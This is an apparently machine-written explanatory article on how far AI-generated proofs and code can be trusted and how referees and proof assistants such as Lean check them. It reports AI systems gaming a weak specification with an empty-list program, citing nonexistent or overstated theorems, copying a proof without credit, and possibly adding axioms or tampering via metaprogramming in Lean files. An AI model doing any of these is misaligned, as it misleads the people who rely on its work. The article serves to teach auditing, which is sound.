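# Reliability of AI-produced proofs, code and bug reports, and readiness for high-stakes use

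## What it means to rely on AI output

Relying on AI output means acting as though it were correct. A mathematician who cites an AI-written theorem relies on it, as does a company that ships AI-written code or a software project that rushes out a fix because of an AI-written report of a security hole. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code and generate more of both. As of 2026, they produce work that until recently only specialists could do, and many of the people who receive it cannot easily tell whether it is right.

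The meaning of "right" depends on the kind of output. A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from accepted assumptions and earlier results. It is correct if every step follows, so one bad step can invalidate a hundred-page proof. Mathematicians write almost all proofs in prose and symbols and leave out whatever an expert reader can fill in, so in practice a proof is correct if competent readers could close its gaps. In a stricter sense, a proof is correct if it is written in the formal language of a proof assistant, such as the program Lean, and passes the assistant's check of every step. The two senses mostly agree because, according to the philosophical paper *Epistemic Value of Proof*, logicians designed formal systems to capture the arguments mathematicians already made.

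A program is correct if it does what it should on every input it may meet, including untested ones. A bug report is a claim that someone else's program misbehaves in a specific way under specific conditions. A vulnerability report includes the further claim that an attacker could use the fault to do harm. Such a report is correct if the fault exists in the version named, other people can reproduce it, and the consequences are as stated. A report that quotes the code accurately can still be wrong, for instance because no attacker can get data to the faulty line.

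### Specification, verification and validation

All of these definitions depend on a specification, which is an account of what a program or proof should do or show that someone can check it against. Verification is checking that the output meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification is what people need in the real situation. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm phrased these as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

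A program can have a machine-checked proof and still not do what was intended. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and had them write both a program and a machine-checkable proof that the program met the specification. One specification was for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers and removes duplicates, so that 5, 3, 5, 2 becomes 2, 3, 5. A model submitted a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, and the proof checker Lean accepted the model's proof that this program meets the specification.

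Lean made no mistake. The specification set two conditions. The output had to be in sorted order, and for every number x this had to hold:

x is in the output if and only if (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the output).

An empty list is trivially in order. It also meets the other condition, that a number is in the output if and only if it occurs there exactly once. For every number, both sides of that condition are false, which makes the "if and only if" true. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also pass, because the condition doesn't require any number from the input to appear in the output. The specification needed to require separately that the output contain exactly the numbers in the input and that none of them occur twice.

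So validation failed even though verification succeeded, and a single run on a real list would have exposed the failure. Bursuc and colleagues found similar problems when they inspected a random sample of the models' successful answers. They judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poor translations of their originals.

Specifications can also be too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how faithfully AI systems turn informal descriptions into specifications, illustrates this with binary search, a standard method for finding a value in a sorted list. One faulty specification requires each entry to be strictly larger than the one before, so it excludes a valid list that contains three 20s. Another accepts only answers that give a position, so a correct program fails when it reports that the value is absent.

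Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) divide validation into two questions. The first, whether the requirements represent the customer's need, can be asked before anything is built. The second is whether the finished product satisfies that need when representative operators use it in a representative environment. NASA's engineering guidance has a similar distinction between verification, which checks a product against approved requirements in a controlled setting, and validation, which tests it under realistic conditions with typical users. Validating a proof is mostly a matter of reading the formal statement and checking that it is the theorem people wanted, but validating a system that advises doctors also requires observing it in use.

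### Three kinds of reliance

Someone who receives an AI output can check it, accept somebody else's check, or go by how the producer has done before.

A user who checks every output doesn't need to trust the system that produced it. In University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, researchers describing their own work with AI estimate that perhaps three-quarters of its proofs are correct, a rate that would ruin a human colleague's reputation. They still found the tools useful, because a person who can spot an error can often guide the system to fix it. Such checking requires expertise. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, is hard to establish without expert review.

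Trusting a checker means accepting its verdict on each output. The checker may be a referee, a set of tests, a proof assistant or another AI system. The AI that produced the output can then be quite unreliable without much harm, provided the checker rarely misses an error. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields medallist, says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that forcing AI systems to write in a formally verified language would in principle solve most of the problem of convincing but wrong proofs. The user still has to know what the checker checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, together with a version in the proof assistant Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later showed, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that the Lean version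 does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, but the Lean check does not show that the paper's argument is correct.

Trusting the producer on its record means that nobody examines the particular output, just as airline passengers do not test the pilot. Academic reviewers used to rely partly on this kind of trust. *AI in math* (Vels, 2026) reports mathematician Jim Portegies's observation that reviewers could once rely on authors to take responsibility for accuracy and could focus on the quality and relevance of the work. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had put Yang–Mills theory, a framework central to particle physics, on a firm mathematical footing. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until the proof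 appears, outsiders can rely only on the announcement and the company's reputation. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, lists openness to independent verification among the characteristic values of mathematics.

Trusting an AI system's output because of its track record takes far more evidence than checking that output directly, because the record has to support a conclusion about outputs nobody has checked. The lower the acceptable error rate, the longer the record must be. For example, to be 95% confident that fewer than one output in a thousand is wrong, someone must check about three thousand outputs in a row without finding an error. A track record therefore cannot replace checking at the start, though it can justify stopping later.

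Even a long record has to include the failures, because a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. The past cases also have to resemble the next one. NASA tells its engineers not to rely on the "pedigree" of a reused product when they put it into a different system, but to verify and validate it again. The same concern usually applies to AI models, because developers replace them every few months and users keep giving them new kinds of tasks.

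A human expert who handles hard cases seldom fails at easy ones, so we can trust the expert a little beyond their record. It is not clear that we can do the same with AI systems. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao describes errors in AI proofs that are hard to spot but, once found, turn out to be stupid ones that no human would have made. Where AI systems make such errors, their success on difficult problems is weak evidence that they will get simple ones right.

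### Stakes, reversibility and speed of feedback

How much evidence is enough depends on what an error costs. A stylised calculation makes the dependence visible. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, G the gain from acting on a correct one and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting without a further check pays on average if (1 − p)G is larger than pL, which is the same as

p < G / (G + L).

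An error rate just under one half is tolerable if the harm from a wrong output equals the benefit from a right one, but the limit falls to one in a thousand if the harm is 999 times the benefit.

Reversibility affects L. Suppose that a share c of the errors is found in time to be undone, with a loss of R from each repair, and that the rest do their full harm H. Then L = cR + (1 − c)H, and when c is close to one and R is small, even a careless producer may be worth using. Faster feedback raises c. It also limits repetition, because an error that stays hidden for a year can recur in every decision made during that year. But the calculation averages over gains and losses that may fall on different people, and hardly anyone would let an airline justify a crash by pointing to a large enough number of punctual flights. Where the harm is death, regulators tend to set the tolerable rate directly.

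Errors in mathematics are among the easier to recover from, because a written proof doesn't change and anyone can recheck it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. Human mathematicians have also had to repair proofs after announcing them. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, a reviewer then found a serious gap, and Wiles took another year to close it. Such errors waste work and cause some embarrassment, but the damage grows with the number of later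 results that rely on the faulty one, as with the two papers that borrowed the construction.

Developers can patch faulty software, but the harm may happen before they do, and a patch can't undo a missed flight or a cancelled operation. Bursuc and colleagues cite the 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million devices and with them airlines, hospitals and emergency services.

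A landing is over in minutes and can't be undone. A doctor can stop a prescription, but the patient has already taken the earlier doses, and the harm may not show for months. A legislature can repeal a law, but by then people have paid the tax, closed the business or served the sentence. Feedback on a law is also the slowest and least clear, because nobody can observe the same country over the same period without the law. An autopilot makes corrections too fast for a person to review each one, and no proof assistant can certify that a dose will suit a patient or that a benefit rule will do what its drafters hope. Checking every output, which works well for mathematicians, is therefore least feasible where errors are hardest to undo. This pushes users towards relying on the system's track record, which takes a lot of evidence to establish.

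### Polish as a signal of quality

In 2026 the average quality of AI output has risen quickly, but the look of any single output has become a poor guide to whether it is correct. In May OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. In August its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten results on long-standing open problems. The Navier–Stokes result and the 722 manuscripts followed. These are the company's own claims, but Sutherland, who criticises how it published them, told reporters that he expects most of the October proofs to be right or fixable. He also expects some to contain errors, possibly grave ones, and only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version. Readers can no longer judge the rest by the quality of the writing. Tao told Live Science in February that a terrible mathematician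 used to be a terrible writer as well, who would stress the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal."

A clear write-up used to be evidence that a proof was correct, because writing a clear proof took much the same understanding as finding a correct one. Suppose that three in four AI proofs are right, which is a guess, and that careful write-ups are four times as common among right proofs as among wrong ones. The odds that a proof is right start at 3 to 1, and a careful write-up would raise them to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If right and wrong proofs are equally well written, the quality of the writing doesn't change the odds.

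Professional reviewers can also be misled by AI output. *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes an article in the journal *Physics Letters B* that drew on original work by OpenAI's GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took a while to conclude that the article was nonsense, and he expects more papers to pass peer review "because they look technically correct". Software maintainers, and now scientists, use the word "slop" for AI-generated submissions that look competent but have little or no substance.

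Poor writing can also mislead readers about whether a proof is correct. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's October manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Some of those manuscripts may still contain correct proofs of open problems, and the only way to find out is to work through the mathematics.

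## Checking a proof written in ordinary mathematical language

Before a journal publishes a proof, it asks referees, experts in the same field, to decide whether the argument holds. For a typical proof this takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Reading every line is the slowest part of the work and belongs at the end, because quicker checks may already show that the proof fails or isn't new. A sensible order is:

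1. Write down exactly what the proof should establish.
2. Search for earlier solutions.
3. Find the steps that carry the argument.
4. Look up each cited theorem and check that its conditions hold.
5. Try special cases.
6. Read line by line.

AI-written proofs have failed at each of these points. Many of the documented cases come from First Proof, the set of research-level problems on which OpenAI tried an internal model in February 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a second round with new problems, including the referees' objections to 39 AI-written solutions.

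### The claim and whether it is new

Problem 4 of the second round asked for a proof of an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. A system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) gave a long proof of a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Problem 5 asked whether a certain random process has at most one long-run equilibrium. The same system proved that an equilibrium exists, which mathematicians already knew and which doesn't answer the question. On two other problems, a system from Princeton tried to prove statements that are false. A referee with the exact question at hand can notice these failures before checking any of the reasoning.

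Human authors also state theorems carelessly. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most selective mathematics journals. In seven of them, the theorem as printed is false because an assumption is missing. Most of the missing assumptions are trivial, and a specialist would supply them without thinking, but someone from outside the field who applies the theorem might not.

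Searching for earlier solutions matters most when someone says that a problem was open. In October 2025 the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected within hours. As Dir.bg's *Учените разобличиха фалшив "математически пробив" на GPT-5* reports, "open" on his site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the answers. OpenAI researchers then deleted or revised their posts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*.

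Terence Tao pointed out that finding the old proofs in those papers was useful. But the episode was not evidence for Weil's claim that GPT-5 could solve open problems. The same thing happened with a newer model in January 2026. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that one of the Erdős problems it solved (number 397) had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

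A proof is also easier to check when the referee finds an earlier solution it was adapted from, because the referee then only has to check whether the argument still works after the changes. In First Proof's Problem 2, three systems adapted a published proof by the mathematician Richard Schwartz. They kept his labels for points, and none acknowledged how closely they had followed him. The referees judged the mathematics correct but the lack of credit unacceptable.

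### The steps that carry the argument

Most proofs contain a few difficult steps and a lot of routine work. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems often wrote out the routine parts meticulously and passed quickly over the difficult ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did this on Problem 8, which concerns matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence in geometry. Its solution was lucid and covered the easy material at length, but in place of the crucial step it gave a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works.

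The people who set a problem can often say in advance where the difficulty lies. The two mathematicians behind Problem 8 wrote that a solver would have to guess the right answer, construct a certain map and then verify that the map does what it should. They gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of managing the guess and the construction, and a 40–50% chance of a clear and correct verification. None of the four systems passed. A referee without such a forecast can ask what made the problem hard and look for the place where the proof deals with it, because the rest of the proof hardly matters if that part is missing.

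### Cited theorems

Proofs rely on earlier theorems, and each theorem holds only under certain conditions. The referee has to find the theorem in the cited source and check that its conditions are met in the new setting. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI systems in First Proof's first round often cited a real result as though it were stronger than it is.

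In the second round, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro offered a complete proof for Problem 5, which was about equilibria. At the key point, it cited a theorem that guarantees a property "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except possibly on a set of measure zero. The proof used the property as if it held everywhere, but the exceptions were exactly what made the problem difficult. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error.

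Other citations were worse. For Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem from a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and Guth's paper contains no such theorem. For Problem 3, ChatGPT used a lemma that isn't in the works it cited. A slightly weaker version of that lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture, so the cited works could hardly have contained it. In both cases, looking up the references would have been enough to reject the proof, and this takes far less time than following a long argument.

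### Special cases

A general statement has to hold in every particular case, so a single failure refutes it. Problem 3 is easy to test in this way. Take some weights that add up to 1 and give each one a biased coin that lands heads with probability p. Add up the weights whose coins land heads. The problem asks for which values of p this total reaches p with a probability of at least p, whatever the weights. With three weights of 1/3 and p = 0.4, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads. The chance of that is

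3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. Any proof that the inequality always holds at p = 0.4 must therefore be wrong. The referees also used an explicit counterexample to refute a lemma on which UCLA's solution to this problem rested.

Changing the scale is another quick test. Princeton's solution to Problem 4 stated two inequalities about a pair of boxes. Scaling both boxes by a factor c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵. The right side is therefore larger than the left when c is large enough and smaller when c is small enough, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

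A counterexample is worth nothing if it refutes a formula that isn't in the proof. Among the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 is a theorem about games that players repeat many times in parallel. An early audit objected that one of its lemmas had a condition the wrong way round. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, withdraw this objection, which came from their own earlier work. The condition is that, once the players have won a certain set D of rounds, the average of

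P(W̄ᵢ | W_D)

over the remaining rounds i exceeds a threshold δ. Here Wᵢ means that the players win round i, and the bar means that they don't. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. The objection was plausible for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. Anyone who pastes a proof into an AI checker runs the same risk, and should compare every alleged error with the typeset page.

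### Reading line by line

Scientific American reports that in First Proof's first round, AI systems made crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where a reader easily misses them. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said that nobody who understood the words would make such errors, and Tao has said much the same. A referee therefore can't rely on a quick check and has to read even the routine calculations closely.

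Even correct AI proofs can be hard to read. UCLA's solution to Problem 6 was essentially flawless, but one referee found its technical arguments so tangled and unmotivated that they were difficult to check line by line. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer says it takes "quite a lot of effort to convince yourself it's right" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). A referee who gives up halfway should record how far they got, because others can later mistake an unfinished check that found no error for a finished one.

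### How many proofs hold up

First Proof began as an informal experiment on 5 February 2026, when eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (minor theorems) from their own unpublished papers and gave anyone a week to prove them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that public models had produced confident proofs of all ten in the organisers' own tests. Two were correct, and a nearly identical proof already existed for one of those.

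The companies did better with their unreleased systems. OpenAI's chief scientist announced that six of its ten proofs were probably correct. OpenAI reclassified its proof of the second problem as wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, leaving at least five that it considered likely to be correct. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia seemed to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one of them. Google's team said that no human had intervened, but the organisers did not verify this. OpenAI's model had human help. Staff suggested that it retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. The organisers did no formal grading. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage.

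The organisers ran every system themselves in the second round. They collected ten new problems whose solutions had never been public. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call AI models repeatedly and have them check and revise their own work. Thirty paid experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Nature called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

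The grades followed journal practice. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers told referees who were unsure whether an error was minor to ask themselves if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without seeing the correction. Solutions with correct mathematics passed no matter how badly they were written.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
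|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, the figure most news reports gave. For someone who receives a single solution, the more relevant figure is the share of all solutions that passed, which was 17 of 39, or 44%. In at least five of the failed solutions, the system labelled its answer as partial. Excluding those five, half of the solutions passed. Technical faults spoiled part of Princeton's run and left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, so the systems might have done slightly better without them. On the other hand, ProofCouncil spent $951 on Problem 4 and still failed.

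These rates apply to hard problems. The organisers had tried the candidate problems on several other models for up to 30 minutes each, and those models solved none of the ten in the final set. A user with easier questions should see fewer failures, and the models available in autumn 2026 are newer than the ones in the test.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate from a very different set-up. In July and August 2026, the organisers invited anyone to prove ten formulas for mathematical constants such as π. They had unpublished proofs of eight and knew of none for the other two. They received 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of supporting code, nearly all of it probably produced with AI. After removing superseded versions, they graded 137 proofs of the eight formulas with known proofs. They found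 54 (39%) correct, 30 partial and 53 with major issues, although the participants had thought all of them worth submitting.

Anyone can check the challenge's formulas numerically. A successful check is strong evidence that a formula is true, but almost no evidence that its proof is sound. When the supporting code relied on numerical checks, 6% of the accompanying proofs were correct, compared with 52% when the code manipulated the formulas symbolically. The grading was less reliable than First Proof's because only one person judged each part of a submission, with help from AI-written summaries and a coding assistant.

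Sorani and colleagues also had three AI models grade the same proofs. The models accepted a flawed proof in about 7% of their verdicts and marked down 28% of the correct proofs. In this set, a proof that an AI grader accepted was therefore correct about four times in five. Giving the models prepared summaries and lists of possible issues reduced wrong acceptances to about 5% of verdicts, but the models then marked down 36% of the correct proofs.

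Both tests gave much lower rates of correct proofs than the three-quarters that the University of Washington researchers estimated from their own use of AI. The researchers could choose their questions and steer the system, whereas First Proof allowed no help. That rate depends on the problems and on how people use the system, so none of these percentages applies to a new use.

### The ten results of August 2026

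The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August were checked much more than a typical AI proof. OpenAI says that a version of its model Astra found the arguments using about $2,000 of computing at its public prices. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument. OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. Liu notes that some researchers suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work, which is a dispute about credit rather than correctness.

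Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 written assessments of ten results, at least one for each, and found no confirmed error in any main theorem that still stands. They don't conclude that people have verified all ten proofs. Some assessors worked through the constants and lemmas, while others looked mainly at the structure, and three results had only one assessment. For the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, a statement about the largest possible volume of certain shapes, one assessor asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki class that proof as incompletely verified. They also organised the review project, so their judgement of it is not independent.

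### The 722 manuscripts

Two months later, OpenAI published far more with far less checking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October posted the 722 manuscripts it judged significant enough. Infobae adds that OpenAI described them as raw research data. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says about half of the results went out without full verification. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the findings.

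The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, a plus where a minus belongs or the reverse. A sign error does no harm if the argument later squares the quantity. But it can invalidate a proof that needs two terms to cancel, because a − a is zero and a + a is not, so any step that depends on the zero fails. Retraction Watch reports that one of the withdrawn manuscripts addressed a question about eight-dimensional objects in algebraic geometry. Two papers used its faulty construction and would have failed even if their own reasoning had been correct.

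OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, within a day. This is not an error rate, because hundreds of the manuscripts had not been checked in full. The three withdrawals also came from a single error. Adding the 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised at the same time raises the figure to 17 out of 722, or 2.4%. But Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the revisions as a mixture of repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, which are not equally serious.

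A later check found many more faults. Liu reports that OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of eleven of the company's preprints. OSVerify is his own group's system, and eleven papers is a small sample. A faulty step doesn't always make the main theorem false, so the error rate could be low if only false theorems count as errors and very high if any faulty step does. A reader who only wants to cite the theorem can tolerate a repairable error, but one who wants to reuse an argument from the middle of the proof needs that argument to be correct.

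OpenAI also has not published the failed attempts that Andrew Sutherland asked for or, according to International Business Times, the prompts. If the model had produced 1,000 proofs and OpenAI's own checks had eliminated 600, the remaining 400 might be excellent, but a customer using the same model without those checks would still receive a wrong proof at least six times in ten. The real numbers could be much better or much worse. Infobae reports that several mathematicians also suspect the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specific or contradicted what experts believed. If so, the results are weaker evidence of how the model would do on questions that somebody else chooses.

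Specialists have started reviewing the manuscripts, but slowly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own area, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found that only one had a Lean check. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified papers first, which would have let readers start with proofs a machine had already checked.

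Outsiders can't begin to check the Yang–Mills result because OpenAI has withheld the proof. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October with two others, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles and a disproof of a hypothesis about the speed of algorithms, and released the model's output for those two. The five physicists reviewing the Yang–Mills proof said publicly that they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times. That is a reasonable precaution after the October withdrawals, but it prevents anyone else from completing even the first step of a referee's work. The prize problem asks whether the theory exists mathematically and whether it has a mass gap, a smallest positive mass for its particles. OpenAI has said little more than that its model proved existence.

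### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a written proof is not enough by itself to convince anyone. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, all of which can expose errors. Some computer scientists hoped to verify programs with long formal proofs, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said such proofs would never earn this kind of trust because nobody would want to read or retell them.

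The Association for Human Mathematics criticised the October release, saying that publishing more than 700 files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter against the AI industry's rush to solve mathematical problems. Others were delighted by the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day it came out the start of a new era. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said the claimed result on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, according to Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*.

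If De Millo, Lipton and Perlis are right, reading and reuse should expose errors in AI proofs or strengthen confidence in them, and there are examples of both. Outside readers helped show that OpenAI's proof of the second First Proof problem was wrong. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Other researchers used the method behind one of the August results, on infinite groups that finite ones cannot approximate, to construct new examples.

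The August result on the closest vector problem has even better support. The problem is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point, and OpenAI showed that in n dimensions it is hard even to get within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a later paper that raises this factor to almost n^(1/8). Getting within a larger factor is easier, so if that is hard, getting within the smaller one must be hard too. OpenAI's conclusion therefore holds even if its own proof contains an error, provided the later proof is right and uses the same definitions and assumptions.

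But reusing a result only works as a check if the person reusing it would notice an error. OpenAI's model used the faulty construction in two further papers, and OpenAI published all three. A person who had tried to build on it might have found that it didn't work. Some mathematicians who built on the August results also used AI, so their work is less independent than it looks.

Human scrutiny also has limits, as the seven misstated theorems in the *Annals* show. It is scarce too, though perhaps less so than the reaction to the October release suggests. First Proof's 30 referees spent two days grading 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days, roughly five years of work for one person, though many of them are probably longer than 12 pages. Mathematicians as a group could easily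 find that time, but each paper needs one of the few people who know its area, and that person has to think it worth reading.

Most of the October results may well be true, as the enthusiasts believe. The August results have held up so far, and even Sutherland expects most of the October proofs to be correct or fixable. But specialists had only ten August papers to concentrate on, and each result had a Lean version. More than half of the October results had no Lean version when they appeared. The proof of such a result is a good reason to look into the problem, but other work shouldn't depend on it until a specialist outside OpenAI has worked through its difficult steps.

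## Checking a proof with a proof assistant

A proof assistant replaces the line-by-line reading, which is the slowest part of a referee's work, and it checks page 160 as strictly as page one. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

Much AI mathematics now comes with a proof in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role both in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and in the rival work that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made public hours earlier. Formalising a proof by hand can take months or years. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* reports that a group around Sidharth Hariharan had spent two years on Lean versions of Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs when Gauss, an AI system from the start-up Math, Inc., finished the eight-dimensional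 one. Gauss then turned the 24-dimensional paper into about 120,000 lines of Lean. According to an OpenAI statement that Willison quotes, formalising and verifying the Navier–Stokes result took 17 hours. Although Lean proofs now take much less work to produce, people still have to read the statements they prove.

### How Lean works

Every expression in Lean has a type, which describes what kind of thing it is. For example, 3 has the type of natural numbers. Statements are types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression (a "term") of that type.

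A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. Here is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a pair h and returns its two parts in the opposite order. Lean infers that h.2 is a proof of Q and h.1 is a proof of P, so the new pair has the type "Q and P", as the statement requires. If the parts were in their original order, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

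About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). The idea that a machine could check proofs in this way rests on that definition. Lean's rules are richer than Hilbert's, but applying them is just as mechanical.

Long proofs are too tedious to write out as terms, so users write tactics, which are commands that run small programs to build the term. The kernel, a comparatively small program, then type-checks the finished term. It is the only part of Lean that has to be correct, so a false theorem can't pass even if a tactic contains a bug or an AI chose it for bad reasons.

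Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third, the axiom of choice, lets them pick an element from any non-empty collection. Users can also add their own axioms, and they can prove anything from a false one.

Lean also lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so they can lay out a long argument and fill in the parts later. Lean accepts the placeholder with a warning and records it as an extra axiom.

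### Auditing a Lean proof

In February 2026, just before the First Proof organisers revealed their own solutions, Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be worthless if an AI wrote it without supervision from a Lean expert. The file may add axioms beyond the standard three or use malicious metaprogramming, code that interferes with how Lean processes the file. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets the AI prove it on a technicality. Tao sees a particular risk when an AI wrote the statement as well as the proof. Software can detect the extra axioms and the tampering, but finding a faulty statement usually takes a careful reader.

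An auditor should begin by rebuilding the proof from its source files, using the same versions of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, as the authors did, rather than rely on precompiled files or a screenshot of a successful run. Outsiders can do this on a large scale. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics.

In Lean, the command "#print axioms" with a theorem's name lists every axiom the proof depends on. Any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation. The entry "sorryAx" means the proof has a gap, possibly in a lemma many files away. Some shortcuts use Lean's compiler for a calculation instead of its kernel, and these also appear as extra axioms. They are weaker evidence because the compiler is much larger than the kernel and has more room for bugs.

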